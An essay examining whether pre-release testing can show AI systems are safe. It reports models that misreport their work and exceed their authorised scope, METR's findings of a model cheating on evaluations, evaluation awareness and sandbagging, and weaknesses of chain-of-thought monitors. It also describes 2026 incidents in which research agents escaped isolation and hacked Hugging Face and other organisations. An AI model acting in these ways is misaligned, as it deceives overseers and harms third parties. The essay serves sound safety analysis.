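Less than four weeks later, OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra altogether, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that in internal tests the new version was more deceptive than the old one and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* added that the model would rely on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

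The fault seems to have come with an improvement. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to giving up on hard tasks, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

This is the best single piece of evidence for the second premise. OpenAI gave up a launch in the middle of a race with Anthropic, just before its own developer conference. But customers would also have hated the faults it found, since they don't want to pay for an assistant that misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to be cautious. It would be harder for a company to give up launching a model that customers love and that endangers only other people.

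OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November, together with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in an internal test on recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded by tightening the default limits on security work, and admitted that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted tasks.

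But both new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to report on their work without mentioning obstacles they had met. OpenAI said it was investigating why. A similar fault had helped keep GPT-6.1 from being released, but OpenAI released these models anyway. OpenAI itself decided how much of the fault was acceptable. The fault may have been milder this time, or OpenAI may have accepted more of it in exchange for other improvements.

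### Why companies hurry

The record from 2025 is worse. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers had found some of that model's dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

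Other companies have published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and its safety report some weeks later. Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a report in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying that it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. When a report is late, customers use the model before outsiders can check the test results, though the delay doesn't prove that the company skipped the tests.

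These cases count against a strong version of the first premise, that engineers test their systems as a matter of course. Developers did test, but less when they were in a hurry. OpenAI was more careful with Astra a year later. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on release day and included evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by the research company Apollo Research. Pinker could fairly call that a safety culture learning from experience, but that experience included an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

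Developers have also changed what they promise to do about bad results. When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead committed to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports.

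The reasoning is sound enough to take seriously, because if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will set the pace of development and the world may be no safer. OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to remain more protective than that developer.

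Together, though, the two policies make each company's caution depend on what its rivals do. If one company stops acting on bad results, the policies give the others a reason to do the same. A company is most tempted to cut corners when a rival is close behind, and that is when Anthropic's promise to pause now lapses. The fifth premise, that every capable developer is careful, is therefore tied to the second.

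The rivalry is still intense. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra arrived days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and OpenAI advertised it as beating Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI rushed, but delaying another month would have meant launching after the debut.

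### One careless developer

Most of the safeguards that made Astra's release defensible run on OpenAI's own computers. The company can watch what the model does, stop a suspicious task, limit a risky account and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The developer of an *open-weight* model can't do any of this, because it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and anyone can download them and run the model privately. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals. If somebody later discovers that the model is dangerous, the developer can delete its own copy but not the copies other people have downloaded.

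Researchers can study open-weight models closely, and small companies and poorer countries can use them without depending on an American supplier. These models can't be recalled after release, which hardly matters for a model that can do little harm. It becomes a problem if open-weight developers reach dangerous abilities soon after the leading developers do.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, has twice estimated how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. In November 2024 it found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at about three months. If the lag is still between 3 and 22 months, and applies to hacking as well as to general ability, somebody could publish the weights of a model as capable as the August 2026 Astra between late 2026 and mid-2028. Both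 assumptions are shaky. Developers may also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

The lag gives defenders time. OpenAI says it is reporting the two zero-days that Astra found to the software's maintainers, and it plans to give more defenders access to the model's abilities. Later open-weight models can't use the flaws that defenders repair in those months. How well this works depends on whether the owners of old and neglected systems install the repairs, which careful testing at OpenAI can't influence.

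So one careless developer can make the fifth premise false, even if that developer is months behind the others. The others' care would only have delayed the danger.

American law offers little help here. A bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. The bill might keep officials from using a compromised model, but criminals could still use one against them.

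### Who checks the developers?

Outside evaluators do examine the leading models, and they sometimes disagree with the developer. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, but according to Mint, the AI Security Institute found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulation. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.) The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggested very little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements.

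A company that wanted only flattering results would not have published these. But outside evaluators have no right to access, and companies can refuse them. Mother Jones reports that company policies determine the access given to organisations such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic let four METR researchers spend 11 weeks inside the company for a report on the pace of its research, then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. It has also promised six METR staff access similar to that of employees.

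METR takes no money from the AI laboratories, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain. One co-author of the report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that a person in that position would have to step aside. Evaluators like METR also need a developer's permission to examine its systems, whereas bank examiners, to whom Anthropic often compares them, can inspect a bank's books without its permission.

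President Trump responded with the accord he signed with six companies on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it fits on one page. The accord adds layers of checking inside each company. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor checks both the monitoring and the team, and an independent board committee reads the audits and makes sure the company fixes the problems the auditor finds.

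That is a sensible design, and banks and public companies use something like it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and that its controls do not appear to reach the rest of the industry. All six signatories are American, so the accord does not bind careless developers in other countries.

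After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies that signed the accord had agreed to form their internal teams and hire their outside auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes looser wording for the boards, whose committees "will aim" to meet by the same date. The auditors will work for the companies they audit. Financial auditors do too, but regulators can fine them or end their careers.

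Some legislators want more than promises from AI developers, and independent audits are slowly entering state law. Illinois's SB 315, for example, concerns audits of the largest developers. An audit can establish whether a company follows its own safety plan, but it can't strengthen a weak plan and doesn't by itself give anyone the power to stop a release.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the risk is serious, it can order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release,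 so it will usually act after people have started using a model. If the model is open-weight, withdrawing it won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

### Aircraft and drugs

Some of the falling death rates that Pinker cites come from industries with stricter rules on safety testing than AI has. In the United States, an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified the design, and a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. In both cases the manufacturer does most of the testing, as AI developers do, but the regulator decides what counts as enough evidence.

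| Arrangement | Standing in December 2026 | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own frameworks | In use | The developer |
| White House accord | Signed, with first deadlines at the end of the month | The developer |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | In force | The European Commission, usually after the model is out |
| Gottheimer and Lawler's bill | In committee in the House | The government, if it finishes its review in time |
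| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| US aircraft and drug approval | In force | The regulator, before anyone flies or sells the product |

A regulator's approval doesn't guarantee safety. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The case is a warning about examiners who depend on the company they examine, as AI evaluators do when they need a developer's invitation to test its systems. After the crashes, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, until Boeing had changed it. Nobody could withdraw an open-weight AI model from use in the same way, because people who had downloaded it could keep running their copies.

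The comparison with drugs is in some ways unfair to the AI companies. Drug regulators know roughly what a good trial looks like, but there is no agreed trial that would show an AI model to be safe. GPT-6.2 Astra also came out only eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a review as long as a drug's would be out of date before it ended. Delaying a model also harms people, such as the defenders who could have used it to repair their software.

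A short review still looks feasible, since OpenAI took 27 days between its warning and the release. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced with the Republican Mike Lawler on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to examine a powerful model before release, with a possible extension of another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the government missed its deadline. For now, Trump's executive order of 2 June only invites developers to give the government early access for up to 30 days, and it explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

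Anthropic has shared a much narrower draft with Congress. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to warn it of an imminent danger within 72 hours. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to allow the block.

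A court is a good protection against officials who want to punish a company for its politics. But the government would bear the burden of proof, whereas drug companies bear it themselves. Anthropic's underlying framework would also cover only developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. A laboratory with a smaller budget that copied the leaders and published the weights might fall below both thresholds.

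A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A coalition of campaign groups objected to giving up state laws in return for federal rules in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published on 16 September. The groups asked for compulsory independent audits and binding federal standards that states could exceed.

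The November elections made a federal law more likely, but it is still not likely. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, and expect that the states may move faster than Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats might get some help from sceptical Republicans, but that Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry. If he vetoed a bill and everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

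## Can tests before release show that a system is safe?

The third premise of the testing argument is that if a system is dangerous, the tests reveal the danger. This is true of many dangers, because testers are good at measuring a skill they can define and at checking for a fault they already know about. For example, they can test for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to obey. The security firm Gray Swan has a benchmark of 1,810 such attacks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports an estimated 8.5% chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

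Developers have changed their plans because of results like these. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over faults that its own tests found. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice develop biological weapons.

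In all these cases the tests turned up something worrying. It is harder to know what to conclude when they turn up nothing.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a tester gives a model *n* independent tasks, and on each task the model has the same unknown probability *p* of doing something dangerous. The chance that it does nothing dangerous is 1 − *p* for one task and (1 − *p*)ⁿ for all *n* tasks.

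A high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. If customers then gave the model 30,000 tasks, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean about 90 failures. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but 1,000 trials are too few to show it.

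A failure rate that would hardly matter for clumsy emails would be disastrous for attacks on hospital networks. The worse the failure, the lower the rate people can accept and the more trials a tester needs. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million tasks takes about three million trials without one.

Few tests are that large. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one of the largest, in which staff replayed old conversations with new models. OpenAI warned that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Yet at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If each of them sent one message that week, a fault that occurred once in 200,000 messages would appear 3,500 times. A fault that occurred once in ten million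 would appear about 70 times, but a test of a million messages would have less than a 10% chance of catching it.

Astra's system card gives a small example of a misleading zero. OpenAI tested the model in simulated workplaces, first without and then with a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. Astra's rate of disrupting a service was 0.0% without the policy and 0.3% with it, even though the policy was supposed to make the model more careful. Astra probably had this fault without the policy too, but it was rare enough for one round of tests to miss.

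### When the test differs from the job

The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials are independent and the test conditions match real use. Both assumptions are optimistic. A thousand versions of the same task may all miss the same weakness, so they are much weaker evidence of safety than a thousand different tasks.

In the test with planted bait, for example, Astra never took the bait. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that this result did not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere, because the test had used only two planted services, in unusually hard hacking tasks.

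Two other tests in the same document show why the caution was needed. In one, OpenAI checked whether the tested model would try to get round a second model's refusal to let it run a command. Sol tried in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In the other, the obstacle came from the working environment, such as a message denying access, and Astra looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

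A person would probably see the same lesson in both tests, which is to stop when told no. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have expected a figure near zero in the second. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that surround the model in normal use, so the 19% isn't a rate of harm. But it shows that a perfect score may be little help in predicting what a model will do in a situation that looks almost the same.

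Benchmarks can also miss a fault that isn't deliberately hidden. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The training made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as supporting a false belief or giving unsafe medical advice, but barely changed their scores on standard benchmarks.

Testers can reduce this kind of mismatch by making their tests more varied and realistic, but that may not be enough if the system can tell when it is being tested.

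### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a plan to keep a powerful AI in a sandbox, watch how it behaves, and release it only if it is friendly and responsible. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes his objection that a friendly AI and an unfriendly one would both behave well in the sandbox, the unfriendly one because good behaviour is the way to get out. Bostrom called the unfriendly AI's later change of behaviour the *treacherous turn*. It comes when the AI is strong enough to gain more by acting against people than by cooperating with them.

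The objection is that good behaviour in tests cannot rule out a dangerous system that behaves well whenever it is tested. To use invented numbers, suppose that before any tests a reader thinks a system is 90% likely to be safe, 8% likely to be dangerous in a way that tests would reveal, and 2% likely to be dangerous but behave perfectly whenever it is tested. If thorough tests then find nothing, they eliminate the 8%, and the chance that the system is safe rises to 0.90/0.92, or about 98%. The other 2% is the chance that it is dangerous but behaves perfectly in tests. Another million clean tests would not change these figures, because such a system passes them as reliably as a safe one.

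Even in this example the tests were worth running, since they cut the chance of danger from 10% to about 2%. The objection is also much weaker if the mimicry is imperfect. A mimic that slipped in 1% of tests would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through a thousand independent tests. To defeat thorough testing, a system would have to recognise nearly every test and almost never slip.

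A system doesn't need much intelligence to behave differently under test. Muehlhauser gives the example of *digital organisms*, small computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. When a researcher tested how fast they replicated, they evolved to "play dead" during the test, and Muehlhauser reports that they sped up again afterward. The programs didn't plan this, but the ones that survived the test were those that happened to stay still during it.

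The case shows that selection can produce the pattern Bostrom described, at least when the test is always the same and the programs have many generations to adapt to it. It is weak evidence that a modern AI would plan to behave that way.

### Recognising a test and cheating on it

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment in training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model had to answer questions about dangerous skills after learning that a high score might lead its developers to remove those skills. In another, researchers gave it unrealistic tasks and checked whether it would falsely mark them as complete. Bengio and colleagues reproduce extracts from o3's *chain of thought*, the working a model writes before it answers. In both tests, o3 wrote that the task might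 be a test.

The training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the researchers found that a model took fewer covert actions when it recognised that it was being tested, and they could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. In an experimental training run, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. If training makes a model both better behaved and better at recognising tests, test results alone can't show how much of the good behaviour will continue in real use.

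System cards from 2026 suggest that the problem has continued. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In its card for the more powerful Mythos 5, the company described the rates of evaluation awareness as significant and the awareness as "not always verbalized". Counting the times a model writes about being tested therefore underestimates how often it is aware of being tested.

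OpenAI also showed a model some conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. GPT-5.2 labelled almost 100% of traditional tests correctly and mislabelled only 5.4% of real conversations as tests. This measures how well a model can distinguish the two when asked, but doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

A model can also recognise a test without cheating on it, just as a student who knows she is sitting an exam may still answer honestly. Astra's system card calls reasoning about how people will grade, reward or monitor the model *metagaming*. It uses *oversight gaming* only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test is supposed to measure. A high rate of metagaming is a reason to doubt a good result, but it doesn't invalidate the result unless the model also games oversight.

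Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Evaluators call this *sandbagging*. These experiments are evidence that models can sandbag. Because the researchers supplied the motive, the experiments don't show how often a model would do it unprompted.

Anthropic tested for the effect more directly in Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the patterns inside the model that represent being tested, then checking whether its behaviour got worse. According to the model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, cooperation with misuse increased modestly and most other results changed little. The change would probably have been larger if the model had been concealing a strong tendency to do harm. But the method was better at reducing what the model wrote about being tested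 than at reducing recognition it left unwritten, so some awareness may have remained.

Anthropic also offered an innocent explanation for the increase. A model may consider whether a strange request is a test as part of deciding whether it is an attempt at misuse. A real criminal's request would then raise just as much suspicion, so suppressing that suspicion in a test would make the model look worse than it is. thezvi replied that this should not be hard to check.

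### Three measurements of one model

Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes in half of its attempts. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

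METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained information about the expected answer instead of working it out. The test result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score the runs in which Sol cheated.

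| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies far beyond the tasks' reliable range |

At 11.3 hours, Sol would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, while at 270 hours it could do work that takes a person nearly seven working weeks.

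Each rule is defensible, but each has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may make the result too low, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly had it been unable to cheat. Counting it as success credits Sol with solving problems it never solved, although finding a loophole is a skill that a hacker would value. Leaving the runs out removes the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

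METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI ability and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That is sensible when a measurement fails, but the outside check then depended partly on the company's own numbers. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the text before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

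METR found the cheating reassuring in one respect, because it was easy to see. If OpenAI's monitoring catches clumsy misbehaviour, it would probably catch something worse too. OpenAI had also avoided training Sol to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought, because such training could teach a model to hide them. METR said it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

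Astra came out ten weeks later and showed far fewer faults. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI had improved its training, and there is good evidence for this. OpenAI built several of the tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned the answers. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. If Astra was hiding its faults better, the tests would also have found fewer of them.

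Improved training is still the more likely explanation, because Astra evaded OpenAI's monitors mainly in tests where staff had told it to try. But ordinary tests before release can't confirm that explanation. METR thinks confirming it would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

### Safety without a perfect test

If models recognise tests because the tests look artificial, one remedy is to test them on real conversations. In OpenAI's replay method, the company takes recent conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details and deletes the old model's last answer. A new model then writes its own answer, and automated graders check it for bad behaviour.

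OpenAI used the method to predict how often models would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour after release, then compared the predictions with what happened. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. The method would also have exposed a fault that nobody had thought to test for: GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a web search.

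This is probably the best answer so far to the problem of models recognizing tests, but conversations with an older model contain few of the opportunities that only a more capable one could exploit, and those matter most for a treacherous turn. OpenAI says the method supplements hostile testing and does not replace it.

Developers can also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities. This helps only if the danger shows up early and in small ways. Some faults may appear only when millions of people use the model, and a system of the kind Bostrom imagined would wait until the last stage to cause harm.

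Developers can also keep watching after release. OpenAI has extended its internal monitoring of Astra to all outside use that involves tools. If a monitor stopped nine in ten of the 90 failures in the earlier calculation, only nine would get through, and the developer could learn from the 81 it caught. But somebody has to notice a failure before it does damage, which is easier with a long project than with a single destructive command.

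Monitoring also relies heavily on the chain of thought. OpenAI concluded from its tests of Astra that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its reasoning.

The most direct way is to examine the network itself, as researchers do in a field called *interpretability*. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. When Anthropic's researchers looked inside the model, they found signs that it recognised these actions as wrong while it was taking them. A behavioural test would have recorded only the actions. In principle, interpretability could expose even a system that behaves perfectly in every test but badly elsewhere, because the system must somehow work out whether it is being tested. But Bengio and colleagues warn that current methods rely on major simplifying assumptions. These methods can provide clues, but they can't yet show that a model is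 safe.

Pinker's best reply is that engineers keep adjusting a technology and never rely on a single test. Several imperfect safeguards together can be much stronger than any one of them. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous act in ten, and they fail independently, only one act in a thousand gets past all three.

AI safeguards don't fail independently, though. The monitors and the replay method both rely partly on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, and so do many measurements of evaluation awareness. If that reasoning became a poor guide to what the model was doing, all of them would become less reliable at once. The chance that they all miss a problem could then be closer to one in ten than to one in a thousand.

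Aircraft engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with test flights alone would take three billion flight hours without one, or more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails, work out which combinations of failures would be fatal, and add backups until the calculated risk is low enough.

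Pinker is right that engineers have never depended on tests alone. AI developers can add backups as other engineers do, but they can't yet calculate how likely a system is to fail. A neural network consists of billions of numbers rather than separate parts with known failure rates, and researchers often can't trace how a given input produced a given output. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists can't yet offer robust, quantifiable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

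## Can a system do harm before it is released?

The fourth premise of the testing argument is that no system can do serious harm before its release. In 2019 this was close to obvious, because a program that could only play Go or label photographs was harmless on a laboratory's computers. A model that writes software and has a network connection can cause more trouble. In January 2025, METR argued that such a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company that built it.

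METR was concerned about three dangers. A thief could copy the model and run it without the developer's safeguards. Someone inside the company could misuse it before outsiders knew it existed. Or the model could act on its own during training or daily internal work, for example by sabotaging research, copying itself to computers the company doesn't control, or recruiting people through persuasion or threats. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these. Scientists who study dangerous pathogens have to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results, and METR wanted similar rules for developers of powerful AI.

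The comparison with pathogens assumes that the model is dangerous, and METR was describing what could happen, so a sceptic could reasonably have asked for an example. In 2026 there were several, in which models acted on their own.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI never planned to release the model that carried out most of the July attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it Internal Model 1 and describes it as a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, built for the company's own use. Even perfect pre-release checks would not have applied to it.

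The trouble began during training, where OpenAI had cut agents off from the internet and from one another in many tasks. On 12 May an agent left a note on an internal software service, asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May an agent had reached the internet. One team at OpenAI saw some of this in late May, but the people who later handled the problem did not know how far it went. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the service. Security staff closed the gaps they knew about, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

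Agents were exchanging messages again the next day. The evaluation, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a piece of software to break into and specified which flaw to use. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced about 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the internal model. The rest were copies of Sol, which the public could already use, though OpenAI had switched off Sol's filters against hacking for the test.

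The attack resulted from a mistake. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would inspect their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. Most of them broke into Hugging Face to look for information about this scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not inspect their work, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had and received full marks without breaking in.

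On the way, agents took over an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. At Hugging Face they ran commands on dozens of servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging. Copies of Sol also put private evaluation data into a public dataset. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* says Hugging Face found that the intruders had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and reported no effect on its other public models and datasets. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's network, where they had administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July.

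### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in three days later. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents started to organise. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

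Most of the attackers had stopped by then. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, ended at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably killed them. OpenAI had not stopped them on purpose, since nobody there knew about the attack yet.

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the chain of thought in many training runs, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In a test that staff built afterwards, adding the ordinary ChatGPT instructions and software cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

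That last figure counts against the fourth premise, which treats the time before release as the safe period. Customers would have used a much better-behaved system than the one in the laboratory. The difference has a good reason, since staff have to remove a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Both facts make strong isolation more important before release than after.

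The outline of the attack is well established, since the victim and the company responsible each investigated and their accounts agree. The agents' reasons are less certain. Wijk and his colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which helped choose their questions, set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their account. It did not pay them. They had about 1,300 records of agents at work, too many to read themselves, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, read most of them. They warn that Sol may have described the agents' conduct too charitably, and they can't rule out that it lied.

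They also did not study how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR had already called for independent investigations that would cover such causes, and had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Other escapes in 2026

OpenAI's agents had also hacked four other services, which the company did not name, Fortune (2026) reported. The company then searched its records for more cases. By 26 September it had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

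On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly reported only 27 cases. The incidents he cites involve the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, among others. No court has tested these claims, and IBTimes UK cautions that not all of the 80 were successful attacks. The number of notifications isn't a count of successful attacks either, because "misaligned activity" is a broad term.

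If Bonta's figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the cases. METR had warned in 2025 that people may be exposed to a risk from a model they don't know exists, because companies develop models in secret. System cards don't solve this problem, because developers publish them for models they release.

Other developers had similar failures, so OpenAI's management can't be the whole explanation. The three versions of Claude that broke into three outside organisations were also in security tests, and at least one company has been a victim of Meta's agents.

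| Date in 2026 | System and stage | What it reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| May and June | OpenAI research models, in training | The internet and control of an internal service | An OpenAI team saw part of it; a crash in July prompted an investigation |
| 8–13 July | Mainly Internal Model 1, in a hacking test | A Modal customer's application and Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
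| 13–19 July | Agents from the same tests | Control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| Disclosed in July | Three versions of Claude, in security tests | Three outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed it |
| 20 September | An unnamed OpenAI research model, in training | An outside chatbot | OpenAI detected it within minutes |

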